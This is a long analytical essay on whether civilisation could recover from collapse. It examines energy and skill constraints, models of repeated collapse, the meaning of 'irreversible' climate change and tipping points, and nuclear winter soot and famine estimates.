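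This would be difficult because it takes so much forest. A hectare of managed woodland might yield three tonnes of dry wood a year, each containing 18 gigajoules of energy. At that rate, matching the energy in the 50 million tons of coal that Britain produced in 1850, at 25 gigajoules per ton, would take about 23 million hectares, roughly the area of England, Scotland and Wales combined. Turning the wood into charcoal would lose at least half its energy, so the area would at least double. A small population on a reforested planet would have that much woodland, but would still have to carry the wood to its furnaces.

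Water and wind can supply electricity. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, over half of what one average American uses in all forms of energy. But making steel, brick and cement takes intense heat, and a society would have to build many generators before it could spare the electricity to produce it. Dartnell, writing in Aeon, judged that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at the least.

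Expensive energy might only delay recovery. A permanent failure would require a trap, and a reply to Rodriguez's draft describes one. If energy and minerals cost too much, the economy might never grow faster than the population, so each improvement would feed more people without leaving a surplus to invest. Such a state would maintain itself, which is the third of the four features that can make a collapse final. The trap is realistic because most farming societies in history lived roughly like this. But at least one society escaped, and a society trying to rebuild would know that escape was possible.

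### Books and the people who can use them

Having an example to copy is evidently not always enough to recover a lost technology. The Romans built the Pantheon with concrete, and it stood in full view for centuries while Europeans had largely lost the ability to make the material. Rodriguez dates the recovery of concrete construction to 1824 and counts this as one of the more troubling cases for her view. In Vanuatu, some islanders forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations.

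She answers that neither society had modern libraries. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, roughly 700,000 of them in countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed allies. *W-Risk and the Technological Wavefront (Nell Watson)* raises the worry that much current knowledge is stored only in people's memories or on media that survivors could not read, and recommends stockpiling documentation from several generations of technology. That is sensible, because a manual for a machine from 1900 would be much more useful to a blacksmith than one for its modern equivalent.

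Population size also affects skill. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and only a few end up better. A large population will usually include some of these better pupils, but a small one may not, in which case the skill declines with each generation. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that many chemists with doctorates would remain even if 99% of people died, and that she would expect whole critical skills to be lost only if around 99.99% died.

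That reassurance holds only while the chemists are alive. If survivors restore some industry within a few decades, people who have run refineries and rolling mills can train their successors, but if they spend a century just feeding themselves, their great-grandchildren will have only the books. Rodriguez agrees that recovery looks much harder once it takes longer than a human lifetime. So if two catastrophes kill the same number of people, the one that delays the start of rebuilding, for example by ruining a decade of harvests, is more likely to be final.

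To show that the work is possible, she cites a machinist who in the 1980s built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. This is good evidence that the materials are sufficient. But he was already a machinist, so we can't infer much from his example about whether people who had never seen a lathe could build one from a book.

### More than one collapse

A society that rebuilds its industry will also rebuild the means to destroy itself, so it could collapse again. If the chance of recovery is 90% after each collapse, independent of earlier recoveries, the chance of recovering from two collapses in a row is 81%, and the chance of recovering from five is $0.9^5$, or about 59%.

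The chance of repeated recovery also depends on whether the recoveries are independent. Someone who says "90%" may be 90% sure that survivors can always rebuild and 10% sure that they never can. The chance of five recoveries is then still 90%, because a world that recovers once will recover every time. MacAskill's estimate of 90% without coal could mean this, an independent 90% chance after each collapse, or something in between.

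*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* sets out three models of what could happen after a civilisation collapses. Each model divides history into stages: struggling for survival, preindustrial, industrial, and a "time of perils" in which people can build weapons that could bring down their own civilisation. It then assigns a probability to every move between stages. The process ends in extinction or in settlements around other stars, which the paper treats as permanent safety. The simplest model gives every successive civilisation the same probabilities. The second lets the probabilities change with each collapse. The third also tracks yearly progress through the time of perils, so that an economic depression can prolong it.

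A simplified version shows why the difference between the first two matters. Let $s$ be the chance that a civilisation with dangerous technology reaches safety, $c$ the chance that it collapses first, and $r$ the chance that survivors rebuild to the same level. If these numbers never change, the overall chance $P$ of reaching safety satisfies

$$P = s + c\,r\,P, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{s}{1 - cr}.$$

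Immediately after a collapse, the chance is $rP$. With $r = 0.9$, a collapse therefore reduces humanity's prospects by a tenth, whatever the values of $s$ and $c$.

Now suppose that later civilisations are worse off. Let $s = 0.5$ and $c = 0.4$ for ours, but $s = 0.2$ and $c = 0.6$ for every later one, with $r$ still at 0.9. The chance of reaching safety is 66% before a collapse and 39% after it, so the collapse now removes about 40% of that chance, although survivors are just as likely to rebuild as before. The numbers are invented, but they show that a high chance of recovery does not by itself make a collapse a minor setback.

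There are physical reasons to expect recovery to become somewhat less likely with each collapse. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* suggests that the first civilisation to rebuild would probably still have coal, that later ones probably wouldn't have economically useful fossil fuels, and that phosphorus reserves might run out around the second or third attempt. Rodriguez also thinks there are enough resources to recover once or even a few times, but is much less sure about many recoveries. However, forests and topsoil regrow, so a society that began rebuilding after ten thousand years might have a better environment than one that began after five hundred. Rebuilt societies might also be more careful with dangerous technology, at least the first few times.

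### Evidence that could narrow the dispute

MichaelA (2020), in *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, proposed collecting estimates from about five experts and using a model to find which estimates most affect the result. A commenter objected that the assumptions would almost entirely determine the result. That is a good reason to distrust the final percentage, but the exercise could still show where the experts disagree, and several of the likely disagreements can be investigated.

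Geologists could estimate, country by country, how much coal people could mine with hand tools and simple steam pumps. If the total is several times what Britain burned between 1750 and 1900, coal depletion is a weak argument against a first recovery. If most of that coal lies in one or two countries, recovery depends on whether anyone survives there.

People could directly test how much of a problem lost skills would be. Volunteers with no relevant training could try to make a lathe, a batch of sulphuric acid and a working generator, using a library and a scrapyard but no outside advice. They could then teach a second group, who would repeat the work after the first group had left. If the second group did better, there would be much less reason to worry about declining skill. Rodriguez suggests a smaller version, in which people try to light a fire and gather a meal using only a survival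 guide and basic camping supplies. Rodriguez also suggests a war game in which experts play power-plant operators, generals and political leaders after a catastrophe.

Farm trials could measure how much people harvest without purchased seed, fertiliser or fuel in places that are already as hot and dry as today's farmland might become. Poor yields there would support her later worry about climate.

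The survival of useful institutions and values matters most in her calculation, but no trial could test it. The nearest evidence is historical and mixed. The Church and Roman law outlasted the western empire by many centuries, but the western provinces that kept them still took more than a thousand years to industrialise.

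## Climate change and the meaning of irreversible

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called climate change an "existential threat", and scientists often describe its effects as irreversible. "Irreversible" may mean that warming will last for centuries, that nobody could restore an ice sheet or a coral reef on a human timescale, or that civilisation could never recover from the damage. There is good evidence for the first two, but only the third would meet Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe. Arguing that civilisation would never recover requires premises about people as well as about the climate.

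Warnings often leave those premises out. *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* compares ice sheets and forests to the planet's vital organs, and describes how the planet's health deteriorates "irreversibly" once they pass their thresholds. Organ failure is usually fatal, but people can go on living on a planet that has lost an ice sheet.

### The case that climate change threatens civilisation

A climate tipping element is a large part of the Earth system, such as the Greenland ice sheet or the Amazon rainforest, that can shift into a different state once warming passes a threshold. The climate scientist Timothy Lenton and his colleagues, in *Climate tipping points — too risky to bet against* (2019), measured the emergency this creates as

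$$E = p \times D \times \frac{\tau}{T},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the damage $D$, $\tau$ is the time people need to react, and $T$ is the time they have left. If people need thirty years to stop emitting greenhouse gases and have fifteen before a threshold, the ratio is 2, and anything above 1 means they will be too late. Lenton's team thought that $T$ might already be close to zero for some elements. They also argued that if one tipping element could set off others, and nobody could rule out a global cascade, then civilisation faced an existential threat.

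The ratio is a useful measure of sharpness because it compares the pace of a threat with people's ability to respond. But it behaves oddly as $T$ approaches zero, because the emergency becomes infinite just when prevention becomes impossible. Lenton and his co-authors acknowledged that, even then, people can still influence how fast the damage arrives.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu, Lenton and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst cases. They count warming of 3°C or more by 2100 as extreme, and report that the world was then heading for between 2.1°C and 3.9°C. They give four reasons for concern. Climate change has contributed to past collapses and mass extinctions. It could trigger other disasters, such as wars or epidemics. It could strain food, finance and government until they fail together. It could also prevent humanity from recovering from another catastrophe.

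Two of their figures show how severe the direct effects could be. Only 0.8% of the Earth's land now has an average annual temperature above 29°C, and about 30 million people live there. If emissions and population follow a medium-high path, about 2 billion people would live in such places by 2070. In the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. A country can use reserves to get through a loss that comes about once in fourteen years, but when losses come about six years in seven, reserves are no help and farmers have to grow other crops or farm elsewhere.

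*Climate Endgame* is mostly an argument about severity. It defines a global catastrophe as the loss of at least a quarter of the world's people, along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, whether or not the loss is permanent. Kemp and his co-authors avoid the term "existential risk" because they find its definition too ambiguous for scientific work. They don't estimate a probability, but call for research that would make an estimate possible.

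In *Climate change and the threat to civilization* (2022), Daniel Steel, Tyler DesRoches and Kian Mintz-Woo describe three ways a collapse might spread. In the first, some vulnerable places would collapse while the rest of the world coped. In the second, a "broken world", cities and some whole countries would collapse in many regions, but some large cities and national governments would survive. In the third and worst, no functioning state would remain anywhere. Working societies in a broken world could still help the others, so the difference between the second and third scenarios matters at least as much for recovery as for the death toll.

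The strongest recent warnings come from a group led by the ecologist William Ripple. In *The 2025 state of the climate report*, Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2025) judged that a "hothouse Earth trajectory" may have become more likely. Their February 2026 paper, *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, describes this as a path on which feedbacks commit the planet to much higher temperatures even if people later cut their emissions. They distinguish this path from the hothouse state at its end, which Eos' *Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse* puts at about 5°C above preindustrial temperatures. The planet could enter the path within decades but would reach the hothouse state only in the far future.

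In October 2026 the group went further in its next annual report, calling the rapid destabilisation of the climate "a diagnosis of the present" and no longer a warning about the future (quoted in CBS News' *Climate change pushed Earth to its limits in 2026*, 2026). Seven of the 16 indicators it tracked were at record extremes. The previous report had counted 22 of 34, but ETV Bharat's *Earth's Climate System Is Entering 'Uncharted Territory', New Report Warns* (2026) points out that the two lists differ too much for a direct comparison.

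### Warming that lasts for centuries

The claim that warming persists is the best established. Susan Solomon and colleagues, in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions* (2009), found that temperatures would not fall significantly for at least a thousand years after emissions stopped. The oceans would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the planet, but they would also take up less heat from the air, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

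Warming in 2300 also depends heavily on future emissions. In the projections that Ripple and colleagues reproduce, median warming in that year is 1.5°C if emissions fall quickly, 3.3°C on a middle path and 9.6°C if fossil fuel use is very high. Calling this warming "irreversible" means that it will last, but people can still limit it, because each tonne of emissions avoided prevents some.

People could in principle reverse the warming by removing carbon dioxide from the air. On the IPCC's central estimate, 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause about 0.45°C of warming. If removing carbon dioxide cools the planet as much as emitting it warms it, half a degree of cooling would require removing about 1,100 billion tonnes, or about 29 years of the world's energy-related emissions at the 2024 rate. Ripple's group doubts that removal on the necessary scale is feasible.

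How far feedbacks could carry the warming is much less certain. If $S$ is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, then a concentration $C$ held constant for long enough produces

$$\Delta T = S \log_2 \frac{C}{280},$$

where 280 parts per million is the preindustrial level. In 2024 the concentration was 422.5. With $S = 3$, the IPCC's best estimate, that gives 1.8°C. With $S = 8$, which Ripple and his co-authors cite as a possible long-term value once ice sheets and vegetation have responded, it gives 4.7°C, close to the hothouse state. That would take thousands of years, however, and the concentration would fall in the meantime if people stopped emitting.

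The group's own figures suggest that feedbacks would add significantly to warming this century, but that most of the warming would still depend on what people emit. According to Daily Sabah's *7 climate indicators hit records as global warming speeds up* (2026), the 2026 report estimates that natural sources such as permafrost, wetlands and wildfires could add 20% to 30% to human-caused warming after 2020 by the end of the century. If people caused another 1.5°C, these sources would add between 0.3°C and 0.45°C.

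### Ice sheets and coral reefs

Some losses would last even if temperatures came back down. Kemp and colleagues cite a model in which about 2°C of warming triggers the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and returning to today's temperatures does not restore it. This is a physical example of the hysteresis in the fold equation. Ripple and colleagues report newer research suggesting that the West Antarctic and Greenland ice sheets may both have passed their thresholds already, which would commit the planet to several metres of sea-level rise even without further emissions.

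The most thorough recent survey of such thresholds is the University of Exeter's *The Global Tipping Points Report 2025*. Its assessment of the physical systems, *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, gives the thresholds in the table below. The times come from a 2022 review in *Science* by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues, which estimated how long each change would take once it had begun.

| Tipping element | Likely threshold | Time for the change |
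|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2°C | About 10 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | About 2°C | 15 to 300 years |
| Mountain glaciers | About 2°C | 50 to 1,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | About 1.5°C | 500 to 13,000 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | About 1.5°C | 1,000 to 15,000 years |

The thresholds are much less precise than they look in the table. Ripple's group gives a range of 0.8°C to 3.4°C for Greenland, so the world may have passed that threshold already or may not reach it this century.

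Coral reefs are the clearest case of a sharp loss. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C, and between January 2023 and May 2025 heat stress severe enough to bleach corals affected about 84% of the world's reef area. Bleached corals have expelled the algae that feed them. They can recover if the water cools soon enough, but repeated heatwaves leave them too little time. The Planetary Security Initiative's *Report by the University of Exeter, Global Tipping Points October 2025* (2025) describes the loss of functioning reefs as virtually certain even if warming stabilises at 1.5°C. However, Peter Mumby, a coral scientist at the University of Queensland, accepts that reefs are declining but thinks some could adapt and survive 2°C of warming.

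An ice sheet disappears far more slowly, and people can still affect the pace after the ice sheet has passed its threshold. Lenton's team estimated that Greenland might take 10,000 years to melt at 1.5°C of warming but less than 1,000 years above 2°C. Losing the vulnerable part of West Antarctica would raise the sea by about three metres. That is 15 centimetres a century if the rise is spread evenly over 2,000 years, and 60 centimetres a century if it is spread over 500. Engineers could keep up with the slower rise in many places, but the faster one, on top of other sources of sea-level rise, would force people to abandon parts of many coastal cities.

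Coral reefs disappear faster than ice sheets, but their loss may be easier to reverse. If some corals survive in cooler water and the oceans cool, reefs could regrow over centuries or longer. An ice sheet would take many thousands of years to regrow from snow, and would do so only in a climate colder than the one in which it began to disappear.

### How long a system can stay past its threshold

Crossing a threshold briefly may not be enough to tip a slow system. The fold equation shows why if we add a constant $k$, the number of years the system needs to pass through one unit of time:

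$$k\,\frac{dx}{dt} = a + x - x^3.$$

Suppose conditions start at $a = -0.3$, where the working state is 0.79, worsen to −0.5, well past the threshold of −0.385, and later return to −0.3. The system recovers if $x$ is still above 0.34 when they return, and it takes about 3.2 units of time to fall that far. People therefore have 16 years to bring conditions back if $k = 5$, and 1,600 years if $k = 500$. After a fifty-year overshoot, the fast system does not recover when conditions return, while the slow one has only fallen from 0.79 to 0.77.

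The outcome also depends on how far conditions improve afterwards. If they return only to −0.38, just inside the threshold, the system can spend about 2 units of time at −0.5 without collapsing, instead of 3.2. If they settle at −0.40, which is past it, even the slowest system eventually collapses.

Global Tipping Points draws the same conclusions for the climate. Systems that respond quickly, such as coral reefs, limit how high temperatures can safely peak. Ice sheets can tolerate a temporary overshoot, but they limit how long it can last and how warm the climate can stay afterward. The report recommends bringing warming below 1.5°C before 2100 and eventually below 1°C, which is cooler than today.

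This gives some reason not to treat a crossed threshold as a lost cause, but the overshoot still has to end, and most tipping elements would make that harder by adding to warming once they tipped. Ripple and colleagues cite model results in which a temporary overshoot raises the risk of tipping by up to 72% compared with no overshoot. People could also see an ice sheet barely change for decades and think they have plenty of time to act when most of that time has gone.

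### From a lost ice sheet to a lost civilisation

Even if it were certain that the West Antarctic ice sheet had passed its point of no return, concluding that civilisation could not recover would require evidence about societies that ice-sheet models cannot provide. The damage would have to destroy people's capacity to meet their basic needs nearly everywhere, and survivors would have to be unable to restore that capacity by moving, growing different crops or building differently.

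Rising seas alone don't meet the test for irreversible collapse, because they flood coasts but not interiors. Even losing all its territory need not end a society, as Steel and colleagues argue in the case of Tuvalu. Extreme heat would also affect interiors, but the figure of 2 billion people exposed to it comes from overlaying maps of projected population and heat. It doesn't predict how many of them would move, adapt or die. Many would be poor, and other countries might not admit them, so the suffering could be enormous. That still wouldn't necessarily make recovery impossible.

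The Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, is probably a better candidate. It could collapse within decades, which would shift tropical rain belts and disrupt farming on several continents. It features in 45% of the interactions between tipping elements that Global Tipping Points assessed. But the 2025 report calls the likelihood of a collapse uncertain, because there are few suitable models and observations. For the loss to be final, harvests would also have to fail over most of the world, not just in the regions that cooled or dried.

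Kemp and colleagues think that a failure caused by climate change would probably begin in one region and spread through food prices, finance, migration and conflict. They do not expect physical damage to bring down civilisation directly. A spreading failure is more plausible than a single worldwide shock, and it means that much depends on how governments respond, for instance whether they ban food exports during a shortage.

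### The critics' case

Bill Gates's memo *Three tough truths about climate* (2025), published on 28 October, shortly before that year's UN climate conference, argues against what he calls the "doomsday view" of climate change. Worland (2025), reporting in *Time* on the "firestorm" that followed, quotes him as dismissing the idea that warming would "decimate civilization". Gates accepts that climate change is serious and wants emissions to reach zero. But he thinks people will be able to live and thrive in most places on Earth, and that governments should not take money from health and development to pay for emissions cuts. He cites University of Chicago research in which projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half after accounting for expected economic growth in poor countries.

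Gates is probably right that climate change won't end humanity, but *Climate Endgame* is also concerned with lesser disasters. It defines a "global decimation" as the loss of a tenth of the world's people, which would leave more than seven billion alive. Gates's point about growth is stronger, because richer people can afford cooling, sea walls and imported food. But it assumes that the growth will happen, and a spreading crisis of the kind the paper describes could prevent it.

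The climate scientist Michael Mann, who co-wrote the state of the climate reports, replied to Gates in an article titled *You can't reboot the planet if you crash it*. That is a fair statement about ice sheets, but people might still rebuild their institutions on a planet they could not restore.

Mike Hulme, a geographer who has long criticised emergency language, welcomed the memo. His *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’* (2025) calls climate change a real but relative risk, "not existential", and considers global temperature a poor target for policy. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), by Shinichiro Asayama, Hulme and colleagues, argued against telling the public that only a fixed number of years remained. When the date passes and ordinary life continues, people may stop believing the scientists or conclude that it is too late to act.

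The science of tipping points partly supports Hulme. Different parts of the climate system have different thresholds, none known precisely, so there is no single date after which effort becomes pointless. The risk rises with every tenth of a degree of warming. But thresholds do exist, and a policy that ignored temperature could meet its other goals while warming crossed several of them. It is also unclear whether alarming messages discourage people. *Climate Endgame* reports that the evidence on fearful and hopeful messages is mixed, even across meta-analyses.

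In *The Precipice*, Ord gives climate change about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He points out that even with 20°C of warming, many coastal areas would have no days too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. In *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), John Halstead built several models of the risk that climate change directly causes extinction, and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 over all time. The estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more partly because Ord's includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, while Halstead's covers only extinction.

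Both estimates depend on how likely extreme warming is, and neither is a measurement. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that the IPCC has narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5°C and 4°C, which makes the worst outcomes less probable. But *Climate Endgame* gives an 18% chance that a doubling would cause more than 4.5°C of warming. Someone who thinks the danger lies in extreme warming will therefore learn little from the narrower likely range.

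### When something else goes wrong

The best reply to these low estimates is that they mostly leave out how climate damage affects other risks. Kemp and his co-authors use "latent risk" for damage that is manageable in stable times but dire during recovery from another disaster. A world that has used up its grain reserves on repeated maize failures might cope for years, and then starve when a new disease strikes its wheat. Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo also include this vulnerability to outside shocks among the ways climate change could lead to collapse. The 2026 state of the climate report, quoted in Common Dreams' *2026 State of the Climate Report 'Shows a Planet Reaching Its Limits'* (2026), makes a similar point about warming interacting with food insecurity, pathogens and geopolitical instability.

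Ord's figures show how much this could matter. He puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. If climate damage made the other dangers 1% more likely, say by raising a 10% risk to 10.1%, it would add nearly 0.17 percentage points to the total, more than the 0.1 points he assigns to climate change directly. Ord accepts that one danger can increase others, so this is not an objection to his method. But nobody has measured the 1%, and a critic could reasonably say that climate change has little effect on some of the largest risks in his total.

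One proposed remedy for climate change could turn a slow problem into a sudden one. Some researchers suggest cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic stopped the flights, most of the warming the particles had masked would return within a decade or two, at a time when people were least able to respond. Kemp and colleagues consider this "termination shock" the largest danger of such schemes. They conclude that the schemes might typically turn out better than unchecked warming but could be worse in the worst case.

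But a worldwide collapse would also end most industrial emissions. If Solomon and her colleagues are right, temperatures would then stay roughly level for centuries. There would first be a jump as pollution from burning fuel cleared, because it reflects some sunlight and now hides up to about half a degree of warming. Thawing permafrost could add more. Survivors would mostly face a hot climate that had stopped getting much hotter, which is easier to adapt to than one that keeps changing. The case for a final collapse therefore depends heavily on how much warming people cause beforehand. Large areas would still be suitable for simple farming at 2°C, but nobody can say with confidence how much farmland would be left at the 9.6°C projected for 2300 on the highest emissions path.

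## Nuclear war and the prospects after it

A large nuclear war would also change the climate, but much faster than greenhouse gases do and for a much shorter time. Blast and fire could kill hundreds of millions of people within days. Smoke from the fires would block sunlight, and the resulting harvest failures could kill billions more within about two years. Most of the smoke would clear within a decade or so. Anyone who thinks such a war would be final therefore has to explain why the survivors would die out, or why they could not rebuild once the sunlight returned.

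### What the warnings claim

The American journalist Jonathan Schell made the best-known early case that nuclear war could be final in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He worried most about the ozone layer. Nuclear fireballs produce nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone, and the extra ultraviolet light could harm crops, blind animals and break up the ecosystems people depend on. Schell argued that nobody could know whether a full-scale war would cause human extinction, because nobody could run the experiment and learn from the result. He concluded that people had no right to gamble in such ignorance and should act as if they knew it would.

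Schell's argument works only if extinction is a serious possibility, and researchers are still studying the mechanism he stressed, an increase in ultraviolet light at the Earth's surface. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations of a war between India and Pakistan and a larger one between the United States and Russia to examine how this increase would affect human health. Schell's argument depends at least as much on how it would affect crops and ecosystems.

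Smoke soon replaced ozone as the main concern. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) points out that the world's 70,000 nuclear weapons far outnumbered its military targets, so a war would almost certainly have hit cities. The astronomer Carl Sagan was one of five scientists who introduced the term "nuclear winter" in 1983. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that winter, he argued that the cold and dark caused by the smoke might lead to human extinction, and tried to estimate how many lives would be lost. If five billion people lived in each century and humanity lasted another ten million years, 500 trillion people were still to come. The loss from extinction would then be about a million times the loss from a war that killed several hundred million people. This factor of a million applies only if the war leaves no lasting population, which Sagan too described as possible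 rather than expected. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a related comparison in 1984.

Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University and probably the best-known nuclear winter researcher today, usually claims less. Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026) reports his view that starvation could kill "most of humanity". The subtitle of *Earth in Flames* (Robock, 2025), which he wrote with the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, compares nuclear winter to the fate of the dinosaurs, which suggests something closer to extinction. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters in 2025 that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), relays the argument that a superpower would destroy itself by launching its full arsenal even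 if nobody fired back, but he acknowledges uncertainty about how much smoke there would be and how high it would rise.

So these warnings are about either mass death or extinction. None of them gives an argument that the outcome would fall in between, with people surviving but never regaining an industrial civilisation.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat flash from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If there is enough fuel and the weather is right, the fires merge into a firestorm, which drives a strong column of hot air and smoke upwards. The important part of the smoke is soot, or black carbon. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere has almost no rain and very little vertical mixing, so soot can stay there for years.

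Soot can also lift itself. It absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it, as the atmospheric scientist Joshua Coupe explained to Eos. Once high enough, the soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The land cools within weeks, and the oceans cool more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. Crops grow slowly in the cold and dim light, and frost may kill them before they ripen. How many people starve depends on food stocks, trade, and whether farmers keep feeding grain to animals.

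We can write the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere as

$$S = N \times A \times F \times b \times e \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of fires, $A$ the area each one burns, $F$ the fuel on each unit of area, $b$ the share of it that burns, $e$ the soot from each unit of burned fuel, and $h$ the share of soot that gets high enough. Because the factors multiply, moderate errors add up to a large one. If the last four are each half of what a modeller assumed, the soot falls to a sixteenth, and a forecast of 150 million tonnes becomes one of about 9 million.

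But the darkening grows more slowly than the amount of soot. If one layer of soot lets half the sunlight through, a second identical layer lets through half of what remains, so doubling the soot raises the loss of light from 50% to 75%.

### How many people would starve

In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate the famine that would follow six nuclear wars, each producing a different amount of soot. The smaller wars are between India and Pakistan. In the largest, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and there are also attacks on China. The last column gives the number of people without food at the end of the second year.

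| Soot reaching the upper atmosphere | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

When *Extinction of the human species* reviewed the subject in 2025, the two main results were already over 2 billion deaths from a war in South Asia and over 5 billion from a war between Russia and the United States. The model uses the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion. Even in the worst scenario, about a billion people would survive, so the deaths would be unprecedented in scale but would not amount to extinction.

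The famine estimates depend as much on how people respond as on the weather. Xia's team assumed that all international food trade would stop, that half of the grain now fed to livestock would go to people instead, and that each country would keep as many people alive as it could on a minimum ration. Under these assumptions, a war producing 47 million tonnes of soot could lead to 2.5 billion deaths from hunger. The team also worked out the most favourable response to each war, in which people eat all the livestock grain, waste no food at home and share food equally across the world. In that case there would, in principle, be enough for everyone even with that much soot. Much of the death toll therefore depends on whether countries keep trading food, although nobody expects perfect sharing after a nuclear war.

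With 150 million tonnes of soot, crop production would fall by around 90% in the third and fourth years after the war. Most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people, and sharing food could not make up the shortfall.

### The 2025 review and newer models

The US Congress asked for an independent review of this research, and the National Academies published it in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee ran no models of its own and left out fallout. It broadly accepted the proposed chain of events but found large uncertainties at every step, which accumulate along the chain. Researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, or how quickly rain would wash out the soot.

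The committee also objected to the wars that modellers had chosen. Some earlier studies had assumed that countries would fire their entire arsenals, but about half seems more likely. The committee's largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads. If soot scaled with the number of weapons, Xia's figures would imply about 68 million tonnes for that scenario, still more than in her largest South Asian war. But she aimed all 4,400 weapons at cities and industry, and the committee wants scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and other targets, which would burn less.

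Newer simulations have begun to cover smaller nuclear wars. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) simulated the effects of 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot, using a Canadian climate model that had not been applied to nuclear war before. More than two thirds of the soot was gone within a year, compared with less than a third in earlier studies that used different amounts. With 12 million tonnes, the world was slightly warmer than normal in the first summer, because soot still low in the atmosphere sent heat back to the ground. Cooling then returned and lasted for more than a decade.

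Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 million tonnes more than tripled the cooling in years 6 to 15, from 0.17°C to 0.62°C, because denser soot heated itself more and rose higher. So small wars may do less lasting damage than scaling down a large one would suggest. But the model represents the stratosphere only coarsely and became unstable above about 40 million tonnes, so it can't simulate the worst case.

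The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* gives a less reassuring picture of a limited war. In its simulation, the northern hemisphere cools by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of around 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and the effects last for about six years. *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* (Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which small wars in the tropics destroy more ozone than large wars further from the equator.

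### Would the soot get high enough?

The sharpest disagreement is between Robock's group and one led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. Both studied a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. Robock's group had assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018 Reisner's group simulated the fires and found that they would produce about 3.7 million tonnes, not much less, but that nearly all of it would stay below about 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. The group found some cooling in the first five years but no nuclear winter.

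Reisner's group also ran their climate model with the full 5 million tonnes of soot placed high in the atmosphere, and got cooling similar to what Robock's group found. So the two groups largely agree about what soot does once it is there, but disagree about $F$, the fuel on the ground, and $h$, the share of soot that rises that high.

Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had simulated a fire in the wrong kind of place, a suburb of Atlanta around a country club, and used the results to represent crowded cities in South Asia. With little fuel and a steady wind, a fire is more likely to move along a front than to form a firestorm. Reisner's group ran further simulations with more fuel and still saw little soot reach the stratosphere. A commenter on *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* objects that even these simulations fail to reproduce the towering cloud from the Hiroshima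 firestorm. That seems to me a serious objection if the photographs show what the commenter thinks they show, since a fire model should match the one atomic firestorm that people photographed from a distance.

Moisture may explain part of the difference. When water vapour in a rising plume condenses, it releases heat that pushes the plume higher. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found in 2022 that plumes from large urban fires reach the stratosphere only with this extra heat, so a model that leaves it out will keep the soot too low. The same bombs could therefore have quite different effects on a humid day and a dry one.

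Wildfires offer a partial test. Smoke from Australia's 2019–20 fires warmed itself and rose high into the stratosphere, which shows that self-lofting happens. But that smoke contained only about 0.02 million tonnes of soot, less than a two-hundredth of the amount in the table's smallest scenario, and it came from forests rather than cities. Researchers can't burn a real city as an experiment, so the next evidence will have to come from better maps of urban fuel and from several groups simulating the same fire in different models, as the National Academies recommend.

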